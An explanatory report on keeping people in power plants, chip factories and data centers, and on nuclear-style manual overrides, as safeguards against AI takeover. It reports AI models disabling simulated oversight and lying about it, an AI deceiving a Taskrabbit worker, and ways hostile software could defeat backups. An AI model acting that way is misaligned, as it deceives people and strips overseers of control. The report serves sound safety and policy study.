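# Keeping people in power plants, chip factories and data centers as a safeguard against AI takeover

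## The idea and the terms it needs

AI systems depend on chips, servers, data centers and an electricity supply that people build and maintain. Some writers on AI safety propose keeping it that way. They argue that an AI system that would stop running without human labor has a reason not to turn against the people who supply it, or at least has to wait until it can do without them. A related and much older practice, common in nuclear plants and electricity grids, is to keep a person in a position to stop or overrule a machine whatever its software does.

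### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned something close to "go to that spot", which nobody could have distinguished from "collect the coin" while the coin stayed put. This is harmless in a game. The worry is about systems capable enough to give false information, conceal what they do or resist shutdown so that they can keep pursuing a wrong goal when people try to correct it.

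In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control of society's decisions and resources against people's will. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, stresses that the AI systems actively seize power. He distinguishes this from two other ways humanity might lose control, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves or the world slowly becomes too complex for anyone to steer.

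Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI takeover is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behavior in time. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence from 19 experimental studies as "weakly plausible". The grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which were already a generation behind when the paper was written. The case for a safeguard therefore depends more on how bad a takeover would be than on any agreed estimate of its likelihood.

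Uuk and colleagues also distinguish alignment, which concerns what a system pursues, from control, which concerns whether people can still steer or stop it. A misaligned system might remain under control if the measures around it are good enough. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that bear on control: how critical the equipment it touches is, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. Keeping people in power plants is a control measure. If a person has to operate a circuit breaker that software could otherwise operate, the AI can do less to pursue its goals, even though the goals themselves haven't changed.

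AI takeover and human extinction require different amounts of independence from people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, coined the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a test: if every human suddenly died, could the AI systems go on making copies of themselves indefinitely? An AI that killed everyone before it could pass this test would destroy itself too. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND expresses a similar view in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which lists the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things his team thought an AI would need to wipe out humanity. But Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control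 of it while people still do key physical tasks for them.

### Three layers that depend on people

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy today would still cut its output by 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but without farmers they would sit idle. She guesses that keeping current AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, but she would like somebody to map the whole production chain and count them.

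Chips come first in that chain. In Cotra and Lee's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes the kind of task that keeps people inside a chip factory. Staff in Taiwan know the settings a particular machine needs and the faults it develops, and someone with that knowledge has to be on shift to fix it when it breaks at night. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this sort of knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that more capable systems will work it out by trial and error.

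Electricity is the next layer. A large gas turbine weighs more than 400 tons and produces between 100 and 400 megawatts, according to The Real News Network. Its blades spin in hot gas and wear out, so a crew must occasionally shut the machine down, open the casing and replace them. Construction takes far more workers than maintenance. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a labor forecast from a Washington think tank, assumes about six person-years of work for each megawatt of new generation, or 1,200 for a 200-megawatt plant. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US power and grid companies and their suppliers will need around 500,000 additional workers by 2030, in jobs that often take three to four years of training. Builders can stop an AI's expansion by refusing to work, but they can't switch off plants that are already running.

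The last layer is the data center, where hardware fails often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that hardware-related failures caused 78 percent of the interruptions to a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Someone has to go to the rack to make the repair. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence at Google in *HardwareDx*. Monitoring software takes the faulty machine offline, tests run for many hours, and a technician pulls out a part and plugs it back in or replaces it. Then the tests run again.

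Judging by the Meta figures, a data center whose technicians walked out would probably lose capacity gradually, over months rather than days. Software there automatically removes many faulty servers from a job, and spare machines can take over. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If every failure put a server out of action for good, half the servers would still be running after about ten months at that rate. At the higher rate of one failure every 18 minutes, it would take roughly three and a half months to lose half the servers, if each holds eight GPUs. The assumption of permanent failure is too pessimistic, since many faults clear up with a reboot, but a cooling or power failure could shorten these times by taking out a whole hall at once.

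### What a person in the post can do

A *human chokepoint* is a step in a physical system that requires people, who can therefore stop the system by refusing to work or by intervening. The definition covers quite different powers, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

The repair technician supplies labor and can withhold it. Other people authorize, meaning a machine or procedure cannot proceed without their approval. Still others can override, meaning they can stop or redirect a machine that is already misbehaving. They do this with a *manual override*, a control that lets a person command equipment directly, overruling or bypassing the automatic system.

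Google's repair system shows that a worker can have one of these powers without the others. The AI model in *HardwareDx* identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is at fault, the system prescribes the repair, and a technician carries it out. The case goes to human experts for diagnosis only after several attempts have failed. The technician's labor is indispensable, but the job as described includes no say over what the servers compute and no switch for shutting down the site. Refusing to swap a memory module would not interrupt a harmful computation already under way. One technician's refusal also achieves little if a colleague on the next shift does the job, so withholding labor works only if many people do it together. A supervisor at the same site might be able to cut power to the hall without knowing how to repair anything in it.

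Cotra and Lee discuss a possible future in which workers wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical jobs while an AI tells them what to do at each step. Lee thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Such a society would depend completely on human labor, but its workers might have no authority over anything.

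If the person does nothing, an action that needs authorization waits, but a machine that needs overriding keeps running. An override therefore works only if the operator notices trouble in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes loss of control as the point where the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. Authorization helps the operator prevent harmful actions, while an override mostly helps constrain them, since stopping a machine does not repair the damage it has already done.

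*Manual fallback* is the tested ability of people to keep a service running when its automation is off or untrusted. Without it, an override is hard to use. For example, a grid operator may have a working switch for disconnecting an automatic control system. But if nobody on the staff has practiced running the grid by hand, using the switch may black out a city, so the operator will hesitate.

### Dependence by default and by rule

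Almost all the dependence described so far exists because machines cannot yet do the work, so nobody has to enforce it. *Enforced dependence* means using laws, contracts or equipment design to keep AI reliant on human labor after machines become able to do the work, even if machines would be cheaper.

Under Cotra's definition, an AI might be capable of running the entire supply chain and still not be self-sufficient, because people have gone on building and maintaining the power plants. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to deploy robots before the grid failed, although she adds that it might find some creative way out. She expects this gap between capability and adoption to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate as soon as they can. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a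 couple of years. Lee expects people and machines to remain complements for much longer, with machines doing 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person doing the rest. Their forecasts for full self-sufficiency differ by decades. Anyone who wants AI to stay dependent on people would therefore have little to enforce for a long time if Lee is right, but would have to start arranging it before the robots arrive if Cotra is right.

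The changeover may also be hard to see. Cotra expects a period in which people still do assorted tasks throughout the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. During those years, a rule that keeps people in their posts could seem to be working even if they remain only because machines can't yet replace them.

Evidence about today's dependence therefore does little to show whether enforced dependence would last. Better evidence comes from cases where people kept a human in a critical post for safety or security, or learned in an emergency that they could not manage without one.

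### Four questions to ask of every case

1. **What does the human post do?** It may supply labor, authorize, override, or combine these, and a job title is a poor guide to which. It matters too whether the person can stop the whole system or only one part of it, and how soon the stop takes effect.

2. **Does it still work when the software is hostile?** Engineers mostly design safeguards against accidents, and an accident does not look for the weak spot. An emergency button that sends its signal through the computer it is supposed to stop will work on most bad days and fail on the one that matters. This is an example of *common-cause failure*: one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The usual remedy is a *diverse backup*, a second system built on different technology so that it does not share the first one's faults. Isolation is another. An *air gap*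 is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, and a *data diode* is a device that physically lets data pass in one direction only, so that a plant can send out its readings while nothing comes back in. The operator's information needs the same protection, since a person who sees only what the software displays cannot tell when to intervene. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.

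3. **Can someone bypass, deceive or turn the people?** To bypass them is to find another route, such as a robot or a site in another country. Deception leaves them at their posts and misleads them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* retells an early episode in which an AI gave a false explanation to a worker hired through the website Taskrabbit, who then solved a CAPTCHA for it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, in other words a very small human chokepoint, and the AI got past it with the help of a human. People can also change sides, under threat or willingly. Here numbers count. Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors become a serious part of any takeover scenario. Lee's reply on the numbers is that the necessary tasks lie scattered all over the world, so that a mine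 in Chile needs someone at that mine. If he is right, a small band of helpers would not be enough for a long while yet.

4. **What does it cost?** Wages are the visible part. The larger part may be output that never happens because a person is slower than the machine that could have done the job. Even the modest automation of diagnosis in *HardwareDx* cut production downtime by 18.3 percent on Google's GPU machines, and a rule that reserved diagnosis for people would give that up. The bill also grows as machines improve. Cotra uses the word "supremacy" for the stage at which removing people from a sector would raise its productivity, and from then on every mandatory human post is a pure loss in output, with safety as the only return. There may also be too few people to hire. US energy apprenticeships took in 45,000 entrants in 2024, Fortune reports, against the 65,000 a year that the industry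 needs, and that shortage exists before anyone has reserved a single job for humans on grounds of safety.

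## Proposals to keep AI dependent on human labor

Most of the proposals meant to prevent AI takeover are short, and two are reader comments under an essay. The more detailed plans for keeping people able to run power grids and chemical plants mostly address hacked or broken software. They overlap with the takeover proposals, since a grid that people can run by hand is useful whether its software has crashed or a hostile AI has taken control of it. But most of the detailed plans are meant to let people manage without AI rather than to keep AI dependent on people.

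### Lee's case for keeping AI away from weapons and infrastructure

Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra on self-sufficient AI, made an early case in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an essay from about 2023 in his newsletter Understanding AI. He argued that controlling the world takes not only intelligence but also manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, which a rogue AI would initially lack. He noted that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

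In the discussion under the essay, Lee asks how an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers would build an army that could defeat everyone else. He argues that almost anywhere in the developed world it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn what the factory was for. The workers would figure out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the AI chose a deserted Pacific island, it would first need to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops scattered around the world could produce small arms, but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war. Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't. His argument relies on permit officers, welders and dock workers being able to refuse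 to help or report what they see, even though nobody gave them their jobs as a safeguard against AI.

An unsigned reply in the same discussion, apparently also Lee's, concludes that people should avoid putting AI in control of weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. The writer admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do this. Turning the principle into a rule would take a good deal of work, because somebody would have to decide what counts as key infrastructure and whether an AI that merely advises the person at the controls is already in control. One reader objected that keeping AI and robots out of so much of the physical world would cost more than aligning them.

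A different reader doubted that people in the loop would notice anything wrong. Workers at an Amazon fulfillment center take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. An AI that had taken over that software could ship anything to any address, and faked phone calls could persuade the recipients to unpack and assemble the contents. The reply, again unsigned, was that swarms of consumer drones are a long way from world domination. That seems right, but the example still shows a weakness in the principle, because the packers don't know what their work is for and so have no reason to refuse it. Lee's permit officers and factory workers are a better safeguard because they would ask questions.

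### Two rules for robots

Lee's remark about dexterity prompted another reader to suggest banning robots that can do what only human hands can do now, so that computers would keep needing people to maintain them. The reader thought the ban would be worth having just to protect jobs, and that governments could regulate human-sized robots more easily than software. The ban would still allow large, clumsy robots, including military ones that couldn't fully maintain themselves or one another but could destroy any dexterous robots a rogue state had built.

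This ban would be enforced dependence in the full sense. It would apply to robot makers and their customers everywhere, and the reader accepted that the economic cost would be huge.

Another reader proposed a milder rule. Repair robots would take commands only from an operator on site, never over the internet, and one operator could run up to ten of them. The reader thought this ratio would keep the robots economical while leaving a human in the loop. Police and military robots would likewise obey only an officer. The first reader answered that inspectors could detect dexterity more easily than a hidden wireless connection.

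The dexterity ban preserves people's ability to withhold labor, while the on-site rule mainly preserves their authority over the machines that do it. The on-site rule would also involve far fewer people. If each robot did one person's work, Cotra's tens of millions of workers would shrink to a few million, still well above the level at which she worries about defectors. A bigger problem is that the rule governs only where commands come from, and each robot also runs its own software. If that software is misaligned, the operator needs a power switch that bypasses it, which the comment doesn't mention.

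The industry that a dexterity ban would shut down is still small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers could currently make at most roughly 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is about 30 times what they make now, which implies a current output of around 17,000. Production is limited by a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move accurately. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, so a ban would meet less resistance from manufacturers now than in ten years.

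Such a law would also be hard to draft. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra leans toward the view that poor cognitive abilities currently limit humanoid robots' usefulness more than poor bodies do. If she is right, a software update could turn a clumsy, legal robot into a dexterous one overnight. Legislators would then have to judge a robot's body by what better software might do with it, and the law would cover many machines that can barely fold a shirt today.

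### A ban on AI in critical infrastructure

Jennifer Sensiba's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety*, published in CleanTechnica, applies a principle from emergency management to AI. A disaster requires both a hazard and a vulnerability, so a landslide where nobody lives is not a disaster. Most proposed AI laws address the hazard by making companies build safer models. Sensiba supports these laws but expects them to weaken as computers shrink, until someone can build a dangerous AI in a basement, without a giant data center that would reveal it. She therefore also wants to keep a rogue AI away from the things it could use to hurt people.

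Her main suggestion is to ban AI from critical infrastructure such as power generation, gas lines and water treatment plants. Inspectors already visit most of these sites regularly, so she expects they could find illegal AI with little extra difficulty. She would also limit the quantity or type of other resources that anyone can legally place under an AI program, and would deny AI access to dangerous chemicals, explosives and weapons. The proposal is a few paragraphs long and includes no definition of AI or figure for the resource limit.

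The missing definition matters because Sensiba writes both of banning the "use" of AI and of plants that AI should not "control", which would be very different laws for a utility. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes utilities that forecast energy demand with AI and security teams that use it to detect intrusions at machine speed. A ban on use would end both practices, and losing the intrusion detection might make a plant easier for a hostile AI to enter. A ban on control would allow both, but a dispatcher who has followed the AI's forecast every day for five years may not be exercising much control.

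Sensiba's ban on AI would also not necessarily keep people in the plants. A water plant could comply by running largely on conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning, with a few staff on call. If an outside AI broke into the plant's control system, almost nobody would be there to stop it. The ban would create a human chokepoint only if it were paired with a rule on staffing or manual controls.

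*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) favors varying the degree of human oversight. It outlines four modes of oversight for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through physical machines, and matches them to infrastructure sectors by the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of a failure's consequences. The paper addresses ordinary failures. A system trained on situations that statistics can describe may cope badly when one breakdown sets off another, as in a spreading blackout. Regulators would probably find a graded scheme easier to adopt than a ban, but it gives less protection against a misaligned AI, which may gain a useful foothold from a task where mistakes seem to carry little risk.

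### The robot cap in Plan A

The most elaborate proposal to include limits on robots is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the US government makes good decisions throughout. More than a dozen supplements cover the details. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the plan, calls it a wish list.

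In the story, the United States and China agree to confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that both countries monitor. They also let robot production grow at most fourfold each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes an American cap of 80 million robots in 2032. Demand exceeds the cap by so much that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, though the reviewer would expect an even higher price.

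Plan A's cap of 80 million robots is 160 times the number of humanoid robots that Epoch AI thinks the world could currently make in a year, although Plan A may count more kinds of machine as robots. If the cap also rose fourfold each year, it would pass a billion in 2034. A limit that loose would not keep people indispensable for long, but it has other purposes. The reviewer links it to softening economic shocks and making it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal collapses. Astral Codex Ten explains the zones as a way to stop one country from outgrowing and then crushing the other, and to catch anyone who uses new technology to make weapons. As a side effect, the robot cap would still delay AI self-sufficiency somewhat.

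Plan A gives people important posts inside the data centers. The AI systems run in guarded buildings with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices when they enter and leave. Other AI systems watch for suspicious behavior and report it to human monitors, and auditors from both countries check the site. These people authorize and override the AI systems' actions, and the plan depends heavily on them as long as nobody is sure that the AI is aligned.

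The arrangement is temporary, however. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AI systems share human interests, governments give them the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches. An aligned AI could then refuse an order from a leader attempting a coup. Lee's principle would forbid giving AI this control, since weapons come first on his list of things to keep from it. The two proposals disagree about whether AI should depend on people permanently or only until it is aligned. The second view assumes that people will be able to tell when that has happened.

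The reviewer considers the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and suggests leaving it out for the first year or two. The limits on computing could go ahead without the cap, in which case Plan A might not preserve human chokepoints.

### Plans for software that fails or cannot be trusted

The following plans can be justified without assuming that an AI is misaligned. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) argues that students will not spend years training for jobs they expect AI to take, and that employers may stop training people if they think permanent automation is near. If AI systems then prove unreliable, or someone hacks them or shuts them down, there may be nobody left who can do the work. RAND points to COBOL, an old programming language that few people now learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of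 the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment payments running. Written records don't always make up for lost expertise. Nuclear scientists who tried to restart production of certain weapons materials could not reproduce an essential component made in the 1970s and 1980s.

RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, similar to the National Guard. Governments would pay for training places and give experienced workers incentives to stay. Operators would document their procedures and develop a way to run each automated critical system by hand. Reservists would renew their certification periodically and take part in drills. RAND would decide which jobs qualify by starting with the 55 National Critical Functions listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and identifying the roles each one needs, such as grid dispatchers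 and water-treatment operators. States could start pilot programs without waiting for the federal government. The proposal is sensible and quite specific about the steps, but it includes no headcount or budget.

A reserve of a few thousand trained dispatchers would make switching the AI off less disruptive, because they could run the grid manually. This would work only if they also had controls that the software can't lock. The reserve would not make AI any more dependent on people, since data centers would get their electricity whether or not the dispatchers were on call.

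One proposal would require managers of chemical plants to show that staff could run the plant for 72 hours without AI, within agreed margins of error. Staff might, for instance, have 30 minutes to bring a unit to a stable state by hand. Procedures would list when staff must switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice, such as when control actions are unstable, sensor data is corrupted or staff suspect that someone has compromised the system. A console operator could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant technical team. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stayed off, and cybersecurity staff could investigate but not veto an urgent safety decision.

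The operators would keep the ordinary control displays, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and written procedures, but lose the AI's recommended settings and its sorting of alarms. The separate automatic system that shuts a unit down at dangerous pressures or temperatures would stay active. When the AI returned to service, it would at first only give advice while people ran the unit and compared its suggestions with their own decisions. This comparison seems particularly useful because it would show whether the staff could still correctly disagree with the AI.

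The chemical-plant test is the most operational of these ideas, but nobody has reported trying it. The example supporting it is an imagined exercise in which a junior operator realizes that he or she has only learned from training slides how to run a distillation column without the optimizer. The test's numbers are also illustrative. Seventy-two hours would cover many outages and some cyberattacks, but if nobody could trust any copy of the AI model, a plant might have to run without it for months. Crew fatigue would then be as much of a problem as forgotten skills.

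The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a broader policy paper, *Load-Bearing*, on December 3, 2026. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the spread of AI through infrastructure to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They point out that AI both helps manage the grid and depends on it for power. As AI displaces workers, they expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. Writers on takeover worry about the same loss of human chokepoints, though Pendleton and colleagues arrive at it by considering power and water outages.

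*Load-Bearing*, which follows a year of research, makes recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations. Pendleton and colleagues want them to act now, while companies are still building AI into these systems and before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. The case for acting early is at least as strong for preventing AI takeover. Engineers can include a manual valve or a separate control panel much more easily when they design a plant than after everyone who knew how to use one has retired.

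RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to measure how far infrastructure already depends on AI. Researchers are developing indicators of how exposed an organization is to AI, where any fragility comes from, and how mature its safeguards are. They draw detailed evidence from energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. The risks they track include loss of skill among workers. The project will not require companies to keep human operators, but without this information regulators would be guessing when they wrote rules on manual fallback.

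Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, connects this sort of preparation with AI that operates outside anyone's control. He argues that researchers have paid much attention to preventing loss of control and very little to what should happen afterward. His framework combines response, which means containing the AI and neutralizing the threat, with resilience, which includes preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance. Under this framework, RAND's reservists and the chemical-plant drills are also part of a defense against AI takeover, even if they were intended for something else.

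### Limits on the AI itself

All these measures change the AI's surroundings rather than its abilities. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that governments should limit the computing power available for training and running AI. If they followed his advice, there would be much less need to keep a person at the circuit breaker. Lee takes nearly the opposite position, in that he would let a hostile AI exist but deny it the means to do much.

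Plan A contains both approaches. Besides the robot cap, it has a ceiling on AI capability that the United States and China raise together, followed by a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts. To enforce the ceiling, the two countries need to know where the chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It also raises the concern that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

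Keeping people in power plants doesn't depend on finding those chips, and its effectiveness is the same whether the AI comes from a licensed laboratory or a secret project. But it doesn't protect against an AI that can do damage without the plant, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon. Limits on AI capability could prevent that if they hold.

If governments first capped AI while it was still too weak to run a chip factory or repair a turbine, a dexterity ban would be largely unnecessary. Plan A would pause AI at a much higher level, when it could already do most white-collar jobs and tens of millions of robots were available for physical ones. By then, only rules about who may operate factory and power plant equipment would keep people in those jobs, and Plan A's robot cap does not set such rules.

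## Hardwired manual controls in nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators have required manual overrides for decades. Their rules cover details that most AI proposals leave out, such as where the wire from an operator's button should join the equipment. The regulators worried that the computers protecting a reactor could all fail at once, rather than about hostile software, and they wanted operators to still be able to shut the reactor down and cool it.

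### How a reactor trips

A *reactor trip* is an emergency shutdown. In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic drives hold the control rods above the core. When the trip breakers open, the drives lose power, the rods drop, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6 or 7 percent of full power, so the plant has to keep cooling it for days.

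The reactor protection system opens those breakers and starts the emergency equipment. It usually has four separate divisions, each with its own sensors, electronics and power supply. In the Westinghouse reactor that the *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes, the emergency equipment starts when two of the four divisions detect low steam pressure, so one broken sensor can't start it needlessly or keep it from starting. An operator can trip the reactor and start the same equipment with either of two hand controls.

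Four divisions protect well against faults that strike one at a time, such as a burned-out circuit board, but poorly against a mistake that all four share. Regulators worried about shared mistakes before plants had much software. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for such mistakes, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff in reviewing digital systems.

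Software made the worry more serious because the divisions often run identical copies of it. A bug can escape testing and then disable all four divisions at once when an unusual plant condition triggers it. If a manufacturer wants to rule this out by testing alone, the NRC expects it to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with only 40 on/off inputs has about a trillion combinations, which would take about 35 years to test at a thousand per second. Testing them in different sequences would take even longer.

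### What US regulators require

In July 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC ruled on SECY-93-087, a staff paper about new reactor designs. The staff's position, as the NRC recorded it, called for a set of safety-grade displays and controls in the main control room that were independent of the safety computer and built differently from it. The controls also had to work at system level, so that an operator could start a whole safety function with one action instead of opening valves one by one. The commissioners kept the manual controls but decided that they didn't have to be hardwired.

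Nearly thirty years later, the staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, even designs with no diverse automatic backup (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*). The commissioners approved an edited version in May 2023 (Veil 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*). The new policy still calls for independent, diverse manual controls but lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant would be about equally safe.

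That last provision matters to anyone hoping to copy this rule for AI, because as software improves, it will become easier to argue that a plant is just as safe without the manual controls. The requirement has lasted three decades, but it exists to keep the reactor safe, and keeping people in charge is not a goal in itself.

Branch Technical Position 7-19 turns the policy into checks for reviewers. The manual controls should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the software fault could affect. They must cover the functions that prevent an immediate threat to the public, which in today's reactors include stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the core and sealing the containment building. The plant also needs written procedures for the manual actions and operators trained in them. A companion document, Regulatory Guide 1.62, covers both manual controls that work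 through the ordinary safety system and manual controls that are diverse from it, which are the only kind of much use when the safety system itself is faulty.

### The UK EPR's non-computerized backup

British regulators pushed hard on this point with the UK EPR, the reactor design under construction at Hinkley Point C in England. EDF, a French utility, and AREVA, a reactor builder, originally proposed to protect the reactor with two computer platforms, Teleperm XS and Siemens' SPPA-T2000. The regulators objected in April 2009. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes the dispute in detail in its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013).

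The inspector found the design too complex and its computers too closely connected. One company had originally developed both of its computer platforms. Computers in a lower safety class could send signals to the protection system, but British practice allowed data to flow only out of that system. The control room had no manual controls or displays in the highest safety class, so operators had to send some commands to the protection system through a lower-class workstation.

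The inspector also doubted the reliability figures. EDF and AREVA assumed that the shared processing in the main protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands, and the Siemens platform once in 10,000. Nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than one in 10,000 for a computer-based system. One likely reason is the amount of testing a stronger claim would need. The companies later proposed 46,500 statistical tests on one division. If none failed, that would be just enough for 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000, assuming the tests resembled real demands. Supporting the claim of one in 100,000 in the same way would take ten times as many.

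EDF and AREVA raised their claimed failure rates to one in 10,000 for the protection system and one in 100 for the Siemens platform. They then added a third system, the Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS), with a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000. The three new figures multiply to one in a billion, the same as the two original ones. The NCSS let the companies make weaker claims about their software without making the plant look less safe, provided that the three systems fail independently.

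According to the *PCSR* (2012), EDF and AREVA's safety report for the design, the NCSS has four divisions and processes signals with electronics that contain no computers. It can trip the reactor and the turbine automatically, and start some of the emergency equipment. Operators do everything after that from a panel of conventional buttons and indicators. Their commands travel by wire through an interface cabinet and an NCSS cabinet to the electrical switchgear that drives the pumps and valves. With these controls they can bring the plant to a stable state and hold it there until the computers are working again. The only computerized part is a one-way gateway that sends the system's status to the ordinary displays.

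The operator at this panel can override the computers, but the NCSS trips the reactor whether or not anyone approves. That is right for a reactor, because the danger is usually that it keeps running. It also gives the operator limited leverage over an AI, since a data center on a large grid would probably keep its electricity if one reactor shut down.

Regulators still found that the supposedly separate systems shared some components. The NCSS gets many of its readings through the same signal-conditioning equipment as the computers, and some modules in that equipment are themselves computer-based. ONR asked for better evidence, and the companies proposed a diverse version of the equipment. A separate analysis found that the Teleperm and Siemens platforms contained some of the same hardware and software. The companies agreed to replace firmware in one and a network chip in the other. It took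 a component-by-component comparison to discover this overlap, which suggests that a claim of independence is not very reliable without one.

The Siemens-based system also sends the NCSS a "life signal", and EDF and AREVA use the resulting status display in switching to NCSS mode. This connection matters more for hostile software than for accidents because a hijacked computer, unlike a crashed one, could keep sending the signal while doing something else.

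Many other plants have a similar backup, called a diverse actuation system. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes it as a frequent solution where a fault in the digital protection system could have unacceptable consequences. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) calls the AP1000's version "hardwired". But Tuite and Carvajal, in *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, report that the version at the Chinese AP1000 plants Sanmen and Haiyang uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure with software tools. These chips are simpler than ordinary processors, but the NRC counts logic made this way as software, so "hardwired" describes the AP1000 system only loosely, or at least its automatic half. The UK EPR's backup avoids software.

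### Independent failures, shared causes and attackers

The value of a manual backup depends on how often it fails at the same time as the system it backs up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the automatic system fails once in 10,000 demands. The manual backup, counting both the equipment and the operator, fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

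Now suppose that a tenth of the automatic system's failures come from something that disables the backup too, such as a false sensor reading that both rely on. The backup still fails once in 100 in the remaining cases. The chance becomes:

(0.1 × 0.0001) + (0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.0000109, or about one in 92,000.

That is 11 times worse, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Training that made the operator's side ten times more reliable would improve the figure only to about one in 99,000. Separating the systems enough to eliminate half of the shared causes would improve it to about one in 168,000. A plant that can afford only one of these should usually choose separation.

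The one in a million chance of losing both systems assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker who controls the protection software can make it fail at will, so its one in 10,000 chance of failure no longer applies. If the attacker can't reach the manual backup, the chance of losing both is one in 100. If there is an even chance that the attacker has also found a way to disable the backup, the chance of losing both is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.01), or 50.5 percent.

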